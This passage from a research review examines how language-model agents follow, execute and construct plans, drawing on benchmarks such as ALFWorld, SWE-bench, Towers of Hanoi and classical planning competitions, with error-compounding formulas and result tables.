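| 4–5 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| 6–7 | 21.4 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 8–10 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Some of this decline is expected because a longer plan has more steps the agent can miss. If DeepSeek-V4 carried out each step with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it would follow all of the steps in about 37% of plans with four or five steps and 23% of plans with six or seven, which is close to the observed rates. The same calculation gives 23% for Qwen3.6 and 36% for Gemma 4 in the second row, but both did much worse on longer plans than the number of steps alone would explain. Task difficulty, which often rises with plan length, and the limit of 24 actions may also have contributed.

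The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because people often disagree about what counts as keeping to a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 between the two people and 0.31 and 0.34 between each of them and the program. So the program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. In one run, the plan was to take a pillow to the sofa and then go back for a second one. The agent tried to pick up both pillows first and then took them over one at a time, and it's not obvious whether that counts as keeping to the plan.

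Extra attempts at each task explain a small part of the search executor's jump from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld. With DeepSeek-V4, it ran an average of 3.3 plans per task, each in a household that had been reset to its starting state. Most real tasks, including the five-day report, can't be reset like this. When Oota and colleagues ran plain ReAct three times on each task and had the same kind of judge choose a run, it reached 52.6%, and it would have reached only 60.0% if the judge had always recognised a successful run. On SWE-bench, three ReAct runs and a judge did slightly better than search.

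The enforced types without repeated attempts are a fairer comparison with the text plan. DeepSeek-V4 completed 55.6% of the ALFWorld tasks with the predefined executor, 63.3% with the sequential one and 84.0% with the hierarchical one. Making the agent stick to a fixed list added less than 8 points. Most of the improvement came from executors that also revise the plan or split the work among several model calls, so closer adherence to the plan doesn't explain all of it. The hierarchical executor also generally uses more tokens and calls than a ReAct loop. On SWE-bench, it solved 44.2% of problems with DeepSeek-V4, compared with 36.0% for the text plan and 38.4% for no plan.

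The models weren't good at choosing the type of plan for a task. When Oota and colleagues shuffled DeepSeek-V4's choices across the ALFWorld tasks, the expected success rate was 74.5%, slightly above the 72.1% for the original choices. No model's choices did reliably better than the same choices shuffled, on any benchmark. Yet the shuffled choices still beat the text plan by a wide margin, which again suggests that performance depended mostly on the executors.

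Forcing an agent to follow a plan doesn't guarantee success. The sequential executor completed every step of its plans on ALFWorld, including any revisions, and still failed more than a third of the tasks with DeepSeek-V4. The predefined executor completed its whole list in only 59% of runs before it ran out of actions.

### What a deviation means

An agent may depart from its plan because it has forgotten the plan, is following a habit from training, or has noticed that the plan is wrong. In ALFWorld, the agent has to plan before it has seen where objects are. If it plans to take the mug from the countertop but the mug is in a cabinet, it has to depart from the plan.

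When an agent departs from a plan, it is hard to tell whether it is correcting the plan or acting out of habit. Liu and colleagues say that agents replace a poor order of phases with one that works better, and Devstral-small fits this description because it would not patch a bug before reproducing it. It would have behaved the same way, though, if it always reproduced bugs first, whatever its instructions. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder problems, which is better evidence of judgment. But a model can also learn a habit that depends on the situation, such as skipping reproduction whenever the bug report names the faulty file.

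The worse decision can even get the higher compliance score. Suppose the agent with the five-day report has the plan "request data access, analyse, write up", and each item counts as a phase.

| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the data in a shared folder, skips the request, analyses and writes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.76 | Early |
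| Spends day one on an outline, then requests, analyses and writes | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 | A day late |
| Requests access to the wrong data, analyses them and writes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | On time but useless |

Success alone isn't a good measure of how an agent worked. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 trajectories on 47 problems from SWE-bench Verified and classed 10.7% of the successful ones as lucky, meaning the agent reached a correct patch through a weak process. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. AgentLens judges each run partly by its similarity to other successful runs on the same problem, so it may also mark down an agent that found an unusual but sensible route.

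To measure obedience, researchers would have to subtract what the agent does without the plan and use reasonable plans that conflict with its habits. Liu and colleagues' reordered plan comes closest. Even a perfectly obedient agent wouldn't have shown that it can plan, because SWE-agent's developers had already ordered the phases. An agent has to understand a step's purpose to rightly skip it as unnecessary, and that is closer to planning than carrying out the step is.

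## What models do when the whole plan is handed to them

SWE-agent's four-phase plan leaves the agent to decide which files to read and what to change, so the model may still do part of the planning. Other experiments give the model every step to carry out, or a rule that determines every step. They show how far an agent can get without working backwards from the goal when it acts. The results range from fewer than 15 steps to more than a million, and the shorter runs don't always come from weaker models.

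### How long a run lasts without an error

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models a dictionary in which each of 100 common words stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan, and the dictionary contained all the necessary knowledge.

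In one test, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly over long runs. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up each number. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a simpler total, a counter that only goes up by one, stayed accurate where this running total failed. Accuracy also fell with length in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), where models following arithmetic procedures scored about 43 points lower on average with 95 steps than with 5.

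Some decline is inevitable. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. The probability of $H$ correct steps in a row is $p^H$. To find how long a run can be for a given success rate $s$, set the two equal and take logarithms:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

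For even odds of an error-free run, $s$ is 0.5:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 |
| 0.99 | about 69 |
| 0.999 | about 693 |
| 0.9999 | about 6,931 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $H$ is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows runs ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes a much bigger difference on a long task than on a test of single steps. Over the roughly 50 tool calls of a typical Manus task, an agent with 99% accuracy per call would make no errors 61% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would make none 95% of the time.

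### Errors that breed errors

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a run, but in these experiments it fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make all later turns wrong.

Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length matters. It fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

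Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. A likely reason is that models learn in training to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a series of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Models use a similar ability when they imitate the worked examples in a ReAct prompt.

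This is one reason errors at different steps aren't independent. A mistake makes the next mistake more likely. Steps can also differ in difficulty, and then average accuracy hides the few steps where the model usually fails.

Showing the model only its most recent turns helped. The task allows this because the latest total sums up everything before it. Asking the model to recheck its earlier work had mixed results. Reasoning text worked best. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did just as well at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text. The absence of earlier reasoning from the context window may also have helped, since the model approached each turn afresh.

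Reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks and found that failed attempts in the context made them do worse, though the strongest models were less affected. The models tended to repeat similar errors even when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested ten models and found that the more failures a model sees, the more likely it is to repeat them. In both studies, the context contained wrong answers to the problem the model was working on. Each turn of the running total instead brings a new word, so an old mistake may be easier to ignore because it has nothing to do with the current step.

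Agents often have to work with a record of their own failed attempts. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failures that other researchers had annotated and estimated that 48% of those on ALFWorld and 33% of those on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because people can disagree about which steps in such tasks are mistakes.

Reasoning text also increased how much a model could do in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models given many words at once couldn't reliably add up more than about six. With it, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

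### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the solver has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and places it on another, and a larger disk can never lie on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate model call for each move. Every call received the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a two-part strategy:

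- If the previous move didn't involve disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1.

The model returned its move and the new position, which the program passed on to the next call. At step 950,202, disk 2 had just moved to peg 1. The stacks looked like this, from bottom to top:

| Peg | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
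| 0 | 6, 5, 4, 1 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 1 | 17, 16, 7, 2 | 17, 16, 7, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 20, 19, 18, 15 down to 8, 3 | Unchanged |

The model noted that the previous move had involved disk 2, found disk 1 on peg 0, and moved it clockwise to peg 1.

The purpose of this move becomes clear by working backwards. Disk 7 has to go onto disk 8 on peg 2. Before that, disks 1 to 6 must all be on peg 0, so disk 3 has to move onto disk 4. Disk 3 can only do this when disks 1 and 2 are both on peg 1, so disk 1 has to move onto disk 2 there. The model's answer contains none of this reasoning and doesn't need it, because the planning knowledge is in the two rules. They produce the right move at every step, even when followed without understanding why it is right, so a program of a few lines could follow them too.

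To catch mistakes, the program kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, as these were more often wrong. In the worst case, all wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of a single answer and $k$ the required lead. With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the odds of an error-free run would drop to even after 693 moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length, made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

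Voting barely helped in one of the running-total experiments, perhaps because every vote was based on the same long history, including its errors. In the Hanoi experiment, the context for each call included only one previous move.

Some moves were harder than others. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed, the model misread the position rather than the strategy. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a stack, for the top disk and placed disk 13 on it. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one at every step. According to *LEAD* (2026), making one move per call with voting doesn't work for a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, because errors cluster on a few hard steps.

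Some models can also follow a long procedure without voting. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, carried out MD5, a standard procedure that turns any data into a short fingerprint. This took 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. In the hardest version, another model did even the basic calculations. Most completed runs produced the correct result.

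### Why Apple's models failed with the algorithm in the prompt

A few months before the million-move run, Apple researchers used the same puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) to argue that reasoning models have serious limits. They asked models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to write out the entire solution in one reply. The models did well with a few disks, but accuracy dropped to nearly zero at around eight or more. The researchers then added an algorithm for solving the puzzle to the prompt, expecting this to make the task much easier, but accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks. The same happened with Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides.

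A small, constant error rate can produce a similar drop. Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of success. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also gave models an explicit rule for which disk to move next, and found that their failures were consistent with small random errors accumulating.

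A constant error rate can't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with 10. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, even though they had plenty of room left. Shojaee and colleagues could rule out random token choice as the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 did no better when it always picked the most probable token. Errors could still come from steps where the most probable token is wrong.

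The form of the algorithm matters too. Apple's version for Hanoi is recursive. To move a stack, the model first moves everything above the largest disk out of the way, then moves that disk, then moves the rest back on top. With ten disks, it has to keep track of up to ten unfinished instructions at once, whereas the two-part strategy requires only the previous move and the current position. The algorithm for Checkers Jumping is a search procedure rather than a plan. It tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still has to find the solution, and the failure on that puzzle is weak evidence about how well models execute a plan.

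*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the test design. One objection was that long solutions don't fit into the output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes well before this limit and suggested that models shorten their answers before reaching it. But Shojaee and colleagues point out that with ten disks, the first wrong move usually comes around move 100 of 1,023. Shortening an answer would leave the list of moves incomplete, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move.

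Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length isn't the whole explanation. Their prompts were based on Apple's standard ones, which give the rules and the goal but no strategy. When two copies of the model took turns, in most runs they made only legal moves but went back and forth without ever reaching the goal. GPT-4.1 mini avoided such loops. The strategy in its prompt may well be the reason, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

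Lawsen also noticed that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution. Apple removed those puzzles and noted that models already failed on a solvable version with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat. So the number of steps can be a poor guide to difficulty when a model has to find the plan itself.

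Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct, although there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out programs because the models have probably seen the solution in training, which is a good reason not to credit the models with inventing it. But a model that can write the program has the complete plan, so if it fails to write out 255 moves, it is failing to carry out the plan.

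### Which plans help an executor

In the Hanoi experiments, the form of the instructions may have mattered as much as their correctness. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied this with more ordinary tasks in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They had models write two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. Then 126 people and a ReAct agent based on GPT-4o worked through the plans one step at a time. Having a plan usually helped, but it was hard to predict which of the two plans would help more.

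Six reward models, which developers use in training to score a model's answers, gave the higher score to the plan that worked better for the agent in only 35% to 43% of cases, which is worse than chance. Reward models mainly learn what people like, and people were poor at picking the plans that helped them. The plan that worked better for people was also better for the agent in only 57% of maths questions and 63% of trivia questions, so a plan that suits one person or agent may not suit another.

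The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. Both people and the agent made most of their errors while carrying out a correct step. One trivia question asked about the filmmaker Andrew Stanton's notable works. A plan that told people to find his "major films" worked every time, while one that asked for his "biggest box office hit" worked only two thirds of the time, because some people searched for that phrase and landed on an irrelevant page. Both instructions look reasonable, and the difference shows up only when somebody follows them. Si and colleagues avoided this problem with EAGLET by testing plans on executors.

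### What successful execution implies

The million-move run shows that a model can reach a distant goal without working out what any of its actions is for. The two rules would produce the same moves even if the prompt didn't mention the goal, although the moves look planned because disk 1 moves aside just when it would otherwise block disk 3.

The experiment didn't require GPT-4.1 mini to plan, so it doesn't show that the model can't. Meyerson and colleagues note that models given no strategy most often suggest this same one, though they may just remember it because the puzzle is so famous. In a smaller experiment, the researchers let the model split up multiplication problems itself and vote on the splits. With enough votes, the system got all its five-digit multiplications right.

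Failure to execute a plan is equally weak evidence that a model can't plan. A model that makes a mistake at move 100 may still have known the right strategy, as Sinha and colleagues argue about Apple's results. Similarly, a person who knows how to add can get a long sum wrong.

How much a success implies depends on what the plan leaves out. The running total left out nothing, but most written plans are less complete. For the five-day report, the same first step could take any of these forms:

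| Instruction | What the executor still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Send this completed form to the data office now" | Nothing except how to send it |
| "Request data access" | Which data, from whom and through which form |
| "Have the analysis finished by the end of day four" | That the analysis needs the data, that approval takes three days, and that the request must therefore go out on day one |
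| "Deliver the report by the end of day five" | The whole chain |

An agent that succeeds with either of the first two has shown that it can follow instructions and fill in details. With the third, it has to find the right first action itself, so success is some evidence of planning, unless it just tends to request data early.

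## What models do when no plan is given

To choose the right first step for the five-day report without a plan, an agent has to consider what must be true on day five. Researchers test this ability with problems in which the right first step looks no better than the others, or even worse, until the agent works out where each step leads.

### Steps that look good and lead nowhere

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used questions that an agent answers by moving through a graph of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, the agent would go from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. Each question came with a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing facts couldn't cause a failure.

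At every point, each possible step had a score for how promising it looked. The agents differed only in how they used the scores:

- Single step takes the step with the highest score.
- Beam search keeps the eight paths with the highest total scores so far and follows the best one.
- Lookahead follows each option for two steps and picks the one with the highest total.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 continuations of up to three steps, has a model compare them as wholes, and uses the results to revalue the first step. It takes that step and then starts again.

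Wang and colleagues also marked a first step as a trap if it had one of the highest scores but left the answer either out of reach or much further away than another step would have. The first three columns below come from tests on three sets of questions, by default with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is for the set with the most complex questions, averaged over four models and two agent designs.

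| Rule | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average position of first error | Still found the answer after an error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The single-step rule has a high trap rate partly by definition, because a trap must have a high score and this rule always picks the highest-scoring option. In a more informative experiment, the rules did about equally well when the researchers forced every agent to take a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced every agent into a trap. So most of the difference between the rules came from the first decision.

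Larger models had the same problem. In one of the two agent designs, GPT-4o answered 58.2% of the complex questions correctly with the single-step method and 73.6% with FLARE. Llama-3.1-8B with FLARE reached 58.1%, about the same as GPT-4o without it.

### What the proof about greedy choice assumes

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest score in the current state:

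$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) \in \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s, a)$$

Here $\hat{u}(s,a)$ is the score of action $a$ in state $s$. The first proposition is that if action $a$ scores higher than action $b$ in some state, then for any number of steps $H \geq 2$ and any $M > 0$, there is a deterministic environment in which the greedy policy earns a total reward of 0 while another policy earns at least $M$.

A two-step example is enough for the proof. Suppose outlining scores 0.8 and requesting the data scores 0.5, and neither earns an immediate reward. The second step has only one available action, which earns 0 after outlining and 100 after requesting the data.

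| First action | Score | Reward in step 1 | Reward in step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The greedy policy chooses to outline and gets nothing. Replacing 100 with a million doesn't change the scores, so there is no limit to how large the loss can be. Beam search can fail in the same way. If it keeps eight paths and nine useless actions score higher than the request, it drops the request after the first step. An agent that looks one step further sees the 100 and makes the request.

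Looking a fixed number of steps ahead isn't always enough, either. Wang and colleagues show that an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead can lose at least

$$R_{\max} \cdot \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. With ten steps and a lookahead of two, that is three times the largest reward. The environment in this proof places every reward one step beyond what the agent can see.

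The five-day report has a similar structure. An agent that looks only two days ahead would start with the outline, because approval will still be pending whichever action it takes first, and this way it will also have an outline. It has to look three days ahead to see that making the request early brings in the data sooner.

The proof is correct, but it proves less about language models than the paper's title suggests, because calling a policy greedy rules nothing out. Any policy $\pi$ is greedy with respect to some score. One simply gives the action that $\pi$ would choose a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0. A chess program that has searched 20 moves ahead also ends by playing the move with the highest score. In the two-step example, the score could be the total reward that is still attainable after each action:

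$$\hat{u}(s_0, \text{outline}) = 0, \qquad \hat{u}(s_0, \text{request}) = 100$$

Greedy choice is then optimal.

The proposition avoids this by fixing the scores first and choosing the environment afterwards. That is fair if the scores don't depend on what happens later. But a language model usually reads a description of its situation before it rates an action, so its ratings can change with the description. If the agent reads that the data office takes three days, it might score "request" higher than "outline" even though nothing about day one is different. Wang and colleagues say they don't assume the score contains any information about future rewards. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model's scores do.

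The paper's experiments show that the step scores in these graph searches often didn't reflect later consequences. However, the program imposed the greedy rule, so the experiments don't show that a model left to itself would choose this way. A model that writes out its reasoning can compare two futures before choosing an action. One result suggests that training can provide much of the benefit of explicit search. On 200 tasks in the simulated household ALFWorld, ReAct with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for plain ReAct. An agent that had learned by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, less than one task below FLARE.

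### Puzzles that are easy from the goal

In some puzzles, only the first step is hard. One example uses a star-shaped graph with several arms of equal length. The model reads the list of connections, the centre and the tip of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to that tip. The labels are random, so the label of the first node on an arm doesn't show where the arm leads. A model that works backwards from the tip has only one way to go at each step.

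*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) introduced this puzzle as a test for models that write from left to right. The paper reports that models with standard training failed because they couldn't learn the first step, and that training them to write the path in reverse fixed the failure.

In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared left-to-right models with diffusion models, which start with blanks and can fill them in any order. Both kinds used nearly the same network. As the graphs grew, the left-to-right models needed far more training examples. The diffusion models filled in the path from the goal back to the start without being told to.

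Two variations show that this freedom of order caused the difference. Both kinds of model needed about the same number of examples when they had to write the path in reverse. The same was true when they had to give only the first step, because the diffusion models then couldn't write the later steps first. Trainin and colleagues acknowledge that left-to-right models can learn the original puzzle, but these models have to learn to trace a whole arm internally before they write anything.

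These were small models trained on a single puzzle. A language-model agent can instead write the path backwards in its reasoning and then copy it out forwards, so the output order is a serious limit only when the model has to answer immediately.

### Asking a model to plan backwards

*Thinking Forward and Backward* (Ren, Ichter and Majumdar, 2024) had GPT-4o plan both forward from the start and backward from the goal in three tasks. The first was to find the shortest path through a random graph. The second was to turn one list of numbers into another with operations such as reversal. The third was Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time.

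For backward planning, the prompt told the model to write the plan from the goal to the start. The researchers also tried flipping the problem, so that the old goal became the new start. The model then planned forwards and reversed the result. In every condition, it made up to six attempts and checked them itself before submitting one. The success rates, in percent of 200 problems, include:

| Problem | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Forward and flipped attempts mixed |
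|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph with two-way connections, 12 nodes | 82.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 93.5 |
| Graph with one-way connections, 12 nodes | 62.5 | 29.0 | 67.0 | 80.0 |
| Lists (shift, reverse, swap) | 50.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Blocksworld | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 48.5 |

Backward planning did worst in all four rows. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because the model generates text from left to right and its training data may contain mostly forward plans. But flipping the problem requires the same search from the goal, and GPT-4o did about as well on flipped problems as it did planning forwards, except in Blocksworld. Blocksworld goals often specify only some of the blocks, so flipping the problem means first inventing a complete starting position.

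The layout of the prompt probably explains part of the difference too. For one-way graphs, a typical line was "Node 0 points to nodes 1, 8, 10, 11". To go forwards from node 0, the model reads one line, but to find what leads to node 0, it has to check every line. In two-way graphs, each connection is listed under both of its nodes, so it is equally easy to look up in either direction. The backward deficit was 33.5 points for one-way graphs and 8 for two-way graphs. Flipping a one-way graph includes rewriting this list, which removes the disadvantage.

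The graph prompt also told GPT-4o to output only the path, so it could not write out its reasoning first. A model allowed to do so might do better in both directions. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o which direction was easier, it chose correctly for 78.5% of the two-way graphs and 60.5% of the one-way graphs.

Results on whether models do logic proofs better forwards or backwards are mixed. In *LogicTree* (2025), a backward method did worse than forward ones because it needed more steps and because models were more accurate at single forward inferences. In *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025), reasoning back from the statement to be proved did 5.69% better on average than reasoning forwards, with the largest gain on a dataset with long chains. Whether working backwards is harder for language models depends on how the problem is written down and on what the rest of the program does, so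 it doesn't seem to be inherently harder.

Models sometimes work backwards without being asked. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for this in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a model might start from a target of 75 and look for a number that divides it. Before any training on the game, the small model Qwen-2.5-3B did this more often than Llama-3.2-3B or even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

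Reinforcement learning didn't always strengthen the habit. The researchers first taught Llama to check its work, backtrack, set subgoals and chain backwards. Further training on the game Countdown made it check and backtrack more, but set subgoals and chain backwards less. When they taught it only backtracking and backward chaining, it kept using both. Countdown has few possible combinations, so trying them out and checking may work better there. The count also covers only what the model wrote. Later in training, Qwen wrote fewer checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but kept trying one solution after another until it found the right one.

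There is little research on what models do when no plan is given. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Li, Kargupta and colleagues reviewed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 9% studied backward chaining, compared with 46% for step-by-step organisation. They also examined 192,000 reasoning records from 18 models. The models most often started building a solution before working out what the problem required, whereas successful reasoning tended to begin by identifying the relevant features and constraints.

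### From PlanBench to the 2026 models

Classical planning tests are stricter than most agent benchmarks because a program can check every action. A plan is valid only if each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is met at the end. In *PlanBench* (2022), a widely used set of such tests, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT-3 failed most of the Blocksworld cases.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), it solved 224 of 600 Blocksworld problems in which random strings replaced the names, taking nearly two minutes per problem. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. *SokoBench* (January 2026) still described existing benchmarks as showing that models had limited planning abilities, especially on longer problems.

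That summary no longer fits the strongest models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, whose results now include a model from 2026, created 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while some of these have hundreds. The models had no tools, and the planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each solved:

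| System | Normal names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planning program | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings to control for what a model has learned about those words. A model trained on text about trucks and parcels can put loading before driving without inferring why this parcel has to be on the truck. When random strings replace "load" and "drive", the model has to infer the order from the stated preconditions and effects. The planning programs aren't affected, because the logic of the problem stays the same.

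Disguising the five-day report would remove the words "data" and "request", so the agent could no longer rely on the habit of asking for data early. It would read only that one nonsense action has to come three days before another. GPT-4.1 apparently depended completely on familiar words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly depended on them.

The disguise doesn't hide the structure of a problem, and in its reasoning Gemini often recognised four of the domains. For example, it identified a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid as Sokoban, and could then have used strategies it had learned for that game. But it never recognised the other four domains, and there it still solved 134 problems with the disguise, compared with 141 without it. In the domains it recognised, the total fell from 104 to 97. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success.

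A valid plan doesn't always require much search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal stacks from the bottom up. This method works for any Blocksworld problem, so the model has to consult the goal but doesn't have to compare different sequences of moves. Sokoban is a better test of foresight because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems with normal names, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

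### Weak spots in finding the way

Writing a plan involves several skills, and models may not be equally good at all of them. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions were local, such as which actions are possible now or what an action changes. Others were about whether a state can ever be reached, or about landmarks, which are the facts that backchaining looks for because they must become true at some point in every plan.

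A statistical model with two separate abilities explained the answers best. Its formula for the chance of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\cdot\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are how much the question demands of each, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is only 0.18.

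The first ability, which mattered most for local questions, improved with model size and with reasoning text. The second, which mattered most for reachability and landmarks, barely improved. Huang and colleagues also gave the models a coding agent's scaffold and had them keep files of states to explore, states already visited and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use the scaffold, overall accuracy was no better than with reasoning text alone, so written lists apparently can't replace the ability to judge what to put on them.

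This doesn't mean these models can't plan. Showing that a state is unreachable requires ruling out every possible sequence of actions, whereas planning requires finding only one that works. The models were also much smaller than those at the top of Corrêa and colleagues' table.

Models had similar difficulties in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026), where ten of the 50 tasks were impossible. In one kind of impossible task, a parcel had to go to an address in a city whose only truck was missing. A model that asked what has to happen just before the parcel arrives would find the problem. But across all models and methods, only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks ended with the model saying the task was impossible.

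GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the 40 solvable tasks when it reasoned first and then wrote a complete plan, and 40% as a ReAct agent, acting one step at a time. In both cases, a single impossible action meant failure. Agents usually committed to one action after another, although they had enough steps to read the task, plan everything and then carry out the plan. They checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

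This fits Wang and colleagues' account of early commitment better than their graph searches do, because here the model itself decided when to act. The tests covered only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 2.0 models, none of which were specially trained for long reasoning. The loop seems to have made these models, at least, plan worse than they could.

### What long tasks and new proofs imply

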